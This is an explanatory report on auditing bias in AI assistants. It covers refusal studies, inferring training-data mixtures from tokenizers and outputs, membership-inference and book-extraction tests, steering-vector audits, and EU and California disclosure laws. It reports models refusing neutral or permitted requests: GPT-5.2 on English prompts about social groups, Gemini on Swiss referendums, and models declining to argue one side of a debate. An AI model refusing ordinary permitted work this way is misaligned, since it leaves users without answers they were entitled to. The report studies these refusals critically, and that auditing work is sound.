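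Noels and colleagues also found home-country patterns in 2024 models from outside China. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out facts that other models mentioned, so counting refusals alone would have made it look open.

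In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China with invented conflicts between two countries. They swapped the attacker and the victim and kept all other facts the same. A refusal counted as unequal treatment only if it occurred in just one version. Every model treated real rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries or countries at peace with each other. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing one version or disputing its premise. The team also measured how much replies changed when only the opening sentence was different, which helps estimate how much of a gap is noise.

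Sometimes a refusal is the right answer, and the bias is in which groups it protects. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with requests for hostile texts about different nationalities, religions and genders. In one example, a model wrote an essay on why Canadians shouldn't have significant roles in technology firms, but added that it didn't mean to perpetuate stereotypes. The researchers coded this as a partial refusal. If the same model refused outright to write that essay about Pakistanis, it would be protecting Pakistanis better than Canadians.

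Refusals can also favour one side of a debate. *Clash of Languages* asked 11 models to argue for and against positions such as environmental policies, in 16 languages. The study checked every suspected refusal by hand and confirmed 790 among about 74,000 replies. The models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for it, but most of these refusals came from three models.

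#### The same request in another language

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. More than 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals were for prompts about race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that the model was reacting to particular English words. If so, Swahili speakers avoid some pointless refusals, but the model may also fail to refuse when someone asks for abusive content in Swahili.

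In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums when given a short summary in German and on 54% when the summary was in Romansh. Mistral refused 42% in Romansh. Grok refused at least half in French when given more than the summary, but under 9% with the summary alone. Since Barmettler also coded long replies as refusals, some of these differences may come from how well each model followed the instruction to answer in one word.

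How a model avoids answering can also depend on the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models deflected 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from about 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Including deflections widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English. The effect of organising others was almost the same in both languages.

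These figures describe particular versions of the models. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, reports that refusals of controversial requests have declined since 2024. A provider can also change refusal rates without training a new model. After SpeechMap reported that xAI's Grok 4 Fast was refusing more than its predecessors, xAI rewrote the system prompt, and the reasoning version's openness score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%.

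### From test prompts to the refusals that users meet

In the worked example, the assistant refused 60% of requests about its home country. That doesn't mean its users meet a refusal 60% of the time, or anything close to it. The rate they meet depends on what they ask:

overall refusal rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is the refusal rate for one type of request, and w is that type's share of all requests. An auditor can estimate r for each type with test prompts, but only the provider knows w. The next table combines one set of test results with two invented patterns of use.

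| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests, pattern A | Share of requests, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-country politics | 60% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Foreign politics | 15% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Everything else | 1% | 99% | 96% |
| Overall refusal rate | | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The overall rate doubles even though the assistant behaves identically. Without knowing the weights, the auditor could say only that the rate lies between 1% and 60%. Comparisons between languages have the same problem. If Swahili speakers asked about politics more often than English speakers, they would get more refusals even from an assistant that treated each request the same in both languages.

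The 60% may also be wrong for real questions about home-country politics, because the auditor chose the prompts. Qiu and colleagues took their topics from an archive of censored material, but most people who ask DeepSeek about China probably ask milder questions. Noels and colleagues, who simply asked models to tell them about a politician or other public figure, got refusals in 3.3% of replies.

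Public collections of conversations can supply rough weights. The best known are WildChat, with about a million conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a million from a website where people could try 25 models. An auditor can take a random sample, sort it by language and subject, and use each category's share to estimate w. The real questions in each category also make better test prompts than invented ones.

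Estimating how often a rare subject comes up takes a large sample. If two conversations in a sample of 1,000 are about home-country politics, the true share could be anything from about 0.02% to 0.7%. At a refusal rate of 60%, such requests would then add between 0.01 and 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Even the upper end of that range is too low for them to make up a large part of what users experience. Having a program sort all million conversations may not improve the estimate, because if it wrongly labelled 1% of the other conversations as political, it would add about 10,000 false cases to 2,000 real ones.

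These bounds apply to the people in the collection, who may differ from the audited product's users. WildChat's volunteers knew that researchers would publish their conversations, which probably discouraged sensitive questions, and the openly available version leaves out conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic. An auditor can learn little from either collection about people who use DeepSeek's app in China or a chatbot in Nairobi. The auditor can recalculate the overall rate with weights from each collection and report the range. If the range is wide, it is safer to report only the rate for each type of request.

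Refusals also change what people ask. Some users give up on a subject after one refusal, which lowers its share of traffic, and others try again several times, which raises it. The provider's log would give the correct weights for the requests that people still make. The provider could publish the number of refusals and total requests by language and subject without releasing any user's words.

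## Finding the cause of a bias from outside

Suppose the audit of Kenyan history finds that the assistant mentions torture in 18% of its answers about the Mau Mau detention camps, far less often than in its answers about Algeria. The teacher and whoever has to correct the bias will want to know why.

### The identification problem

At least five things could produce this result. The corpus may contain few accounts of the camps, or a filter for "low-quality" pages may have removed Kenyan websites that described them. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid violent detail. The system prompt may ask for answers suitable for children. An output filter may block many of the answers that mention torture, so users mostly see those that don't.

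Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of the same kind of data can't show which is right. If users see torture mentioned in 18% of answers, the base model might have mentioned it in 90%, with later stages removing four-fifths of those mentions, or in 20%, with later stages removing a tenth. Asking another thousand questions would make the 18% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which had happened.

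The cause of a bias matters because different causes need different remedies. xAI made Grok 4 Fast refuse less by rewriting its system prompt, but a gap in the training data may require new text and more training. To narrow down the causes, an auditor needs comparisons in which some stages of development change and others stay the same.

| Comparison | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
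| Base and post-trained versions of an open-weight relative of the model | Corpus and filtering (the base version already has the bias) from post-training (only the tuned version has it) | The closed model may have had different training |
| Developer interface without a system prompt, and consumer product | The model (both show the bias) from the system prompt, search and output filter (only the product shows it) | The provider may use a different model for each |
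| The same questions in two languages | A shortage of text in one language from causes that affect every language | Post-training also differs between languages |
| An open question, and a direct question about the missing fact | Missing knowledge (the model fails both times) from a habit of leaving the fact out (it answers the direct question) | A direct question can prompt a lucky guess |
| Refusals in stock wording, and refusals in fresh wording | An output filter from the model's training | A model can also learn a stock sentence |

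None of these comparisons can show whether a bias comes from the pages the developer collected or from how it filtered them, because pages it never collected and pages it threw away are both missing from the model's training data.

Mor-Lan and colleagues made the first comparison in their study of the American tilt, but this is harder with a closed product. Google's open-weight Gemma models are related to Gemini, for example, but outsiders can't check how similar their training was. An auditor can more safely report which causes the evidence rules out. If the bias also appears through the developer interface with no system prompt, and the provider serves the same model there, the consumer product's instructions are not the only cause.

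Asking the assistant why it left something out is not a useful way to find the cause. Casper and colleagues point out that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the decisions were made.

### Estimating language shares from a tokenizer

An auditor who suspects that the training corpus caused the bias may find a clue in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). Companies charge by the token, so many publish their tokenizers to let customers estimate costs.

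Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes the merges in order, and that order shows which pairs were most common in the sample.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn this order into language shares. Suppose a sample contains only English and Swahili. In every thousand letters, "th" occurs 30 times in English and twice in Swahili, while "wa" occurs 5 times in English and 40 times in Swahili. If the program merged "wa" before "th", then "wa" was at least as common in the whole sample. With s as the Swahili share,

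40s + 5(1 − s) ≥ 2s + 30(1 − s),

so s is at least 25/63, or about 40%. Each further merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and a computer finds the shares that come closest to satisfying them all.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points when they counted pairs in the same kind of web text the tokenizer was trained on, and about 1.7 points when they used Wikipedia instead. The larger error is more realistic because an auditor doesn't know what kind of text a company used. An error of that size would hardly matter for English, but it exceeds the entire share of most other languages.

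Hayase and colleagues estimated that text in languages other than English made up 3.2% of the sample used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39.0% of the sample for GPT-4o's. Among those languages, French had the largest share of GPT-4o's sample, at 2.9%, and Hindi had 1.4%. They estimated that languages other than English made up 3.7% of the sample for the first two generations of Claude. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer, so they couldn't use the method to check whether that share had changed.

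The main weakness of inferring a model's training data from its tokenizer is that a company can train the two on different text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama's tokenizer as trained on the model's data. But Hayase and colleagues inferred that 23.1% of the tokenizer's sample was books, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. The gap was even wider for Llama 3, whose tokenizer extends GPT-3.5's with 27,744 new merges. About 48% of the text used to learn those merges was not in English, compared with just over 5% reported for the model's training text. An auditor who assumed the two datasets were the same would have greatly overestimated how multilingual Llama 3's training was.

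*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each individual token was. The method relies on the fact that a token's frequency falls with its position in the vocabulary in much the same way across languages. In a test with equal shares of English, French, Chinese and Japanese, its estimates of the language shares were off by about 3% of the true value, compared with 9% for the earlier method. On SmolLM, a small model with published training data, the errors were about 6% and 9%, respectively.

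An auditor could use this to estimate how often "Nairobi" appeared in the sample, if the name is a single token. Nobody outside the companies can check such estimates for ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek. Several of the paper's researchers work on Qwen at Alibaba, but they did not compare their estimates with Qwen's corpus.

A vocabulary can also be a clue to the kind of text the sample contained in a given language. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that over 40% of the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several related models were terms from pornography or online gambling. Knowing only how much of the sample was Chinese would not have revealed this. However, OpenAI may have removed many pages containing such terms before training the models themselves. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), rare vocabulary entries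 can also help show whether the sample included a particular dataset.

A tokenizer contains almost no information about viewpoint. A colonial official's history of Kenya and a Kenyan historian's would both be in English and share most of their vocabulary.

### Estimating the mixture from what a model writes

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the make-up of a model's training corpus from the model's own writing, without needing its tokenizer. The researchers train a classifier to sort texts into categories such as web pages, books and computer code. They then give the model neutral prompts, classify what it writes, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of web pages and 20% of books as web pages, and gives that label to 69% of the model's writing. If these are the only two categories, the web share w satisfies 0.9w + 0.2(1 −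 w) = 0.69, so w is 70%.

With six broad categories, the estimates matched 94% to 95% of the true mixture for three of four open models, and 79% for the fourth. The match fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

A good overall match can hide large errors in small categories. For OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the overall match was 86%, but the method estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3% when it was 0.04%. Swahili would be a small category in most corpora. Luo and colleagues have not tested the method on multilingual corpora, and they warn that heavy post-training may distort the estimates. These limits make the method a poor tool for most audits of cultural bias in chat assistants.

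The method can't isolate the effects of filtering either. When the researchers tried to distinguish Common Crawl from C4, a filtered version of it, the match for one Llama model dropped from 95% to 42%.

### Testing for particular texts

An auditor can use a membership test to look for signs that a model was trained on text from a particular source, such as a Kenyan newspaper's archive. Most of these tests rely on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text that was in their training data.

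These tests have a poor record on large models. A common score, the AUC, is the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models, and the best averaged 0.68. One of the two best, which compares a text's predictability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, scored only 0.59 on text from the first stage of training. That stage includes the web pages from which a model learns much of what it knows about the world. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, but a model with 32 billion was no easier overall.

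Other studies found much the same. None of the tests in *CheckMIABench* (2026) did significantly better than guessing on Pythia, a family of smaller open models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a more powerful method that involves training many models for comparison. It detected training texts, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that models are usually trained on each text too few times, and among too many other texts, to memorise it strongly.

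The same paper warns that apparent successes often come from badly matched texts. If an auditor compares a newspaper's old articles with ones it published after the model's training ended, the test could detect changes in topics and vocabulary instead of membership in the training data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used mismatched texts, scores moved by as much as 0.42.

Closed products are even harder to test. Most membership tests need the probability that the model gives each token, but *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that users of ChatGPT and Claude see only text. The paper estimates those probabilities from the models' continuations of a text, and its method does as well as many tests that use the actual probabilities. But those tests are weak, so matching them is not enough to support a claim about one newspaper.

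To support a complaint that a developer left out African newspapers, an auditor would need to show that the newspapers were not in the training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a test for whether a dataset was left out. The test requires token probabilities and a second model that was definitely not trained on the dataset.

Reciting a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence that a model has seen it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that two of four commercial models reproduced most of one famous novel when simply asked, but most of their experiments with books recovered 10% or less of the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) likewise reports that memorisation varies widely by book and by model.

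Recall can therefore show that a text was in the corpus, but failure to recall it is very weak evidence that the text was absent. Models are most likely to memorise texts that appear many times in the corpus, so a model might be unable to recite any of a Kenyan schoolbook that appeared only once. A provider may also block long quotations to protect copyright.

### Using fully open models for comparison

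An auditor can look up the training data of a fully open model, but few models are fully open. Of the open models that Shi and colleagues considered, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 came with the data for all three stages of modern training: pre-training, a middle stage with more selective data, and post-training. The search tool infini-gram can count how often any phrase occurs in a corpus of this size. Shi and colleagues used it to make sure that their "unseen" texts shared little wording with OLMo 2's training data.

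Their results show how easily an outsider could pick the wrong cause. Membership tests worked best on text from the middle stage, so an auditor without the data might have concluded that this stage leaves the strongest trace. The researchers could see the data and traced the difference to the type of text. The middle stage included curated maths problems, which were much easier to detect than anything else.

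An auditor could study the missing references to torture in a similar way. Suppose torture is mentioned in 60% of the documents about the camps in OLMo's corpus, 55% of the base model's answers and only 15% of the post-trained model's answers. Post-training would then be the likely cause, and the auditor could test the model after each step of post-training to find where the mentions disappeared. If the base model's figure were also 15%, a shortage of documents about torture could not explain the omissions, and the auditor would have to look at how the model learned from the corpus.

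Experiments can provide stronger evidence than such comparisons. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on the same amount of text but replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of it with toxic material. Their estimates of the toxic share, based only on what the models wrote, were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Only the data changed, so the data must have caused the estimates to rise. Auditors could use the same design to vary the share of Kenyan sources in a corpus and measure the effect on answers about Kenyan history, though training even small models is expensive for most of them.

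The cause of a bias in OLMo may not be its cause in ChatGPT or Claude. The closed models have different corpora and post-training, and OLMo 2's corpus is overwhelmingly English, which limits what the model can show about Swahili. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that even two models with identical data can differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on choices made during training. Auditors can use an open model to show that a suspected cause can produce the bias, but someone would have to check the provider's records to find out whether it did so in a closed product.

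### What deeper access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the best-known case for giving auditors more access, Casper and colleagues argue that outputs can reveal that a problem exists but give little evidence of its cause. For example, an auditor with only black-box access can't test an output filter separately from the model behind it.

Training data and documentation can help auditors trace a bias to its cause. Knowing that a developer used ratings from an unrepresentative group of people would suggest which social biases to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked. Internal access can also help to show that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If auditors couldn't tell from the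 model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such bias than any number of sample conversations.

Much of this was still a proposal in 2024. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned part of it into a working test in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed texts with feminine or masculine associations, and calculated the direction in which the activity differed, called a steering vector. They then gave the model 1,000 loan applications that didn't mention gender, pushed its internal activity in the feminine or masculine direction, and measured how its credit ratings changed.

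For comparison, they ran two black-box tests on the same applications. One stated the applicant's gender, and the other used first names that belong almost entirely to women or to men. The table shows the effect on the predicted chance that an applicant was a bad credit risk. A negative score means the model rated women as less risky than men.

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Internal steering |
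|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| A Llama 3 8B model adapted for finance | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The first two columns are differences in percentage points. The last is the change per unit of steering, so it is only roughly comparable to them. An auditor who only stated the applicant's gender would have found almost no bias in Llama, whereas the internal test found a clear dependence on gender. In simulated university admissions and medical questions, both kinds of test mostly found little bias, which suggests that steering doesn't create bias wherever it is applied.

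Cyberey and colleagues take the results for names as confirmation that the internal test had found a real risk. The results also show that a better black-box test could find most of that risk in Llama. The internal test was useful because it showed that the simpler test had missed something.

Internal results can be hard to interpret too. The researchers tested Saul-7B, a model for legal text, for racial bias in a simulated criminal trial. Steering it towards features associated with Black speakers raised its conviction score by about 20 points, but a second steering vector, derived from different texts, raised it by less than 5. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 15 points less often than white ones. Users don't steer a model's internal activity, so a large internal effect indicates a risk but doesn't measure how often people receive unfair decisions.

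The study covered gender and race in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and did not test for cultural bias. Its method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction inside the model. The researchers acknowledge that this is a crude simplification even for gender, and it may fit the contrast between "Kenyan" and "British" less well. The auditor would also have to choose texts to represent each culture, and so would again face the problem of finding a fair reference standard.

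Steering doesn't fully solve the identification problem either. The auditor runs the model alone, so a product's system prompt or output filter can't have caused the result. But the test doesn't show whether the model learned the association from its corpus or in post-training. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the test on the base model.

### Showing harm without knowing the cause

An auditor doesn't always need to know the cause of a bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which can show that the car is dangerous without an inspection of its parts. If an assistant leaves torture out of its account of the camps, pupils in Nairobi get a misleading history lesson whether the omission comes from the corpus or the system prompt.

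Auditors would still need such tests even if they had access to the training data. Models trained on the same data can differ, so even a perfectly balanced corpus would not prove that the assistant gives balanced answers.

But the auditor can't establish from outputs what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Intent matters in much of US law, so the lack of this evidence could decide a legal case. A developer who doesn't know the cause is also less likely to fix the bias permanently. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer with only a list of bad answers can do little except train the model on those examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place. The assistant might then mention torture in the Kenyan camps but still omit it from accounts of other colonial wars. A follow-up audit should therefore include new questions about other countries.

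*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests how to give companies a reason to help find the cause of a bias. If auditors presume that a system meets the required standard until someone proves otherwise, the company benefits from keeping its records private. The company has to produce evidence in its own defence if they presume the opposite. A regulator could start with a presumption in the company's favour and reverse it once an outside audit has shown harm. The company, which has the training data, system prompt and filter settings, would then have to explain the bias.

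## What current disclosure laws give an auditor

An auditor can get some information from a company without proving harm. The EU and California require AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, and other authorities collect documents or test results. For the Kenyan audit, it would help to know how much of the corpus came from Kenya, which rules the developer used to filter it, and how often the assistant refuses questions about Mau Mau.

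### The EU's public summary

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. This duty also covers open-weight models. It began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

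Companies fill in a standard form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The notice mainly concerns copyright, but it also says that the summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and protect "language and cultural diversity". It expects researchers to use them to evaluate a model's limitations. These are the most relevant fields for a bias audit:

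| Field | What the company must provide | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | A usable figure, since two models in the middle band could differ 10,000-fold |
| Languages | A description that focuses on the EU's official languages | Each language's share |
| Regional or demographic features | A description, if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give | Any information, if the company decides that it isn't |
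| Public datasets | The names of large ones (over 3% of the public data of that type) and a general description of the rest | How much text came from each |
| Licensed data | Whether the company has licences, and for which media | The publishers' names |
| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, or a shorter list for small companies | How much text came from each |
| Removal of illegal content | A general description of the methods | The rules for selecting "high-quality" text |

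The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets, so an auditor can't use even a complete summary to calculate how much of a corpus is in Swahili or comes from Kenya. The form also leaves out data selection intended to improve a model's capability, so it doesn't show which Kenyan web pages a developer filtered out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls such a mismatch between a law's aims and its required disclosures a "specification gap" and finds it in many proposals for data transparency.

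The list of domains would be the most useful part, because an auditor could look for Kenyan newspapers and universities or count all the Kenyan sites. A site's absence would prove little, because the list includes only the top 10% of domains by size, and a small history site could be in the corpus without being on the list. The Commission recommends that companies tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't listed. A Kenyan newspaper could ask about its own archive, but companies don't have to answer.

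The summary has to cover post-training as well as pre-training. But for answers and ratings written by people, the company only has to describe the data in general terms, and the form has no field for where those people live. The summary does not have to cover web pages that an assistant retrieves while answering.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) puts the model's training text in the top size band. Its only sentence on the mix of languages mentions "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and others, so an auditor cannot tell whether Swahili is 1% of the text or 0.001%. The summary lists types of website, such as patent archives, government resources and "region-specific portals", rather than individual domains. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl.

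One detail that could help an auditor is that OpenAI used AI models to generate training data, partly to supplement languages in which specialised data was scarce. If GPT-6 Astra gives American defaults in a smaller language, one possible cause is that another model with the same defaults wrote part of its training text. OpenAI doesn't name the languages, so the auditor can't tell which ones to check for this effect.

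By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and had graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that the lab believed needed a summary but for which it could find none. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading. An assessor scores a summary 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to 242 metrics, and more important metrics carry more weight. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it.

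| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
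| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The first three rows are fully open models, and the gap between them and the leading commercial models is large. But the grades are a poor guide to how useful a summary is for a bias audit, because the lab designed them around the template and the needs of people such as copyright holders. For example, the image model Bria 3.2 got B+ and A+, but its developer reported using only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. For closed models, the assessors also can't compare a summary with the data. In the first five assessments, one researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, so there is no measure of how well independent assessors would agree.

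Even a highly graded summary may not give useful information about languages. The AI Accountability Lab marked Apertus down for not saying which EU languages were among the more than 999 in its training data. The omission hardly matters to an auditor, who can examine the data directly, and the best summaries are mostly for models like this, where auditors need them least.

One of the more useful descriptions came from a small project, SpeakLeash, which develops the Polish model Bielik. It used an optional comments field to say that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. If Bielik did badly on questions about Kashubian customs, an auditor would know that the developer had at least included some Kashubian text.

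When enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders couldn't look up the pages. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. The number of summaries has since doubled. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too.

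The 46 missing summaries include those for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several of IBM's Granite models, although IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls its list preliminary. Some of these models may not need a separate summary, because the Commission lets a company use one document for several versions if the content is identical. According to the lab, which cites the news site Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

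### Documents for EU regulators

The AI Act also requires most providers to keep a technical file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The contents listed in Annex XI of the Act include where the training data came from, how the company cleaned and filtered it, the number of data points and their main characteristics, and any methods for detecting bias. The file is much closer to what an auditor needs than the public summary is, though Annex XI doesn't specifically require a count for each language or a refusal log.

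Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents than officials do. Independent auditors have no right to either set, and officials must protect the trade secrets in the files they receive. An auditor who finds that a model leaves torture out of its account of Kenyan history can send the results to the AI Office and suggest which records to request, but people outside the office may not learn what those records show.

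### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that were released in 2022 or later and that the public in California can use. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. The table compares these topics with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single statement for all its systems.

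| Topic | OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
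| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It gets some data through partnerships |
| 7. Personal information | May be included |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | May be included |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
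| 10. When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| 12. Use of synthetic data | Yes |

None of the topics covers language or region. The first topic could reveal whose knowledge a system learned from if developers had to name their sources, and the ninth could reveal the filtering rules that the EU form leaves out. OpenAI's answers are too general for either purpose. The statute counts fine-tuning as training, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. An auditor might therefore also hope to learn who wrote the example answers, but OpenAI mentions only "human trainers and researchers".

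Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, compares this statement with Anthropic's. Anthropic addressed the topics one by one and disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler. Neither company identified a specific dataset. The EU rules have produced slightly more detail, since OpenAI named Common Crawl in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor can also compare the two documents for consistency. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU summary it dated the collection of crawled data from about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to older material it obtained later. Both statements could be true, but the auditor can ask the company to explain the difference.

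AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition. How much detail the state can demand depends partly on a lawsuit.

### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 over the state's training-data disclosure law. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to block the law while the case continued. It argued that the law is unconstitutional on three grounds. First, the company said its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish that information takes its property without compensation. Second, it said the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Third, it said the law is too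 vague because it doesn't specify how much detail a developer must give. xAI added that consumers care how a model performs, and that only competitors would benefit from technical details about its data.

xAI also argued that California was targeting training data to influence the views its models express. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument in a March 2026 order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found no sign that the statute was meant to regulate or censor models. He reasoned that some consumers might use the disclosures to avoid models they considered politically biased, but that they were entitled to do so.

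Bernal refused to block the law, treating the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less First Amendment protection than political speech. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers.

On appeal, California argued that the summaries are factual information about a product and help people work out where a system's biases or limitations come from. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" in a July filing. The state also said that xAI hadn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. In a brief supporting California, described in its *xAI v. Bonta*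 (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that transparency laws can reduce this control.

The disclosures published so far help California in court but weaken its case that the law is useful. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that if the state accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose its trade secrets. But OpenAI's statement is too general for anyone to trace a bias to its source. If California demanded enough detail for that, xAI's objections would be stronger.

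The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily block enforcement of the law against xAI, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. The lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

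### Federal purchasing rules on "unbiased AI"

The US government can also demand documents as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy and an honest account of uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

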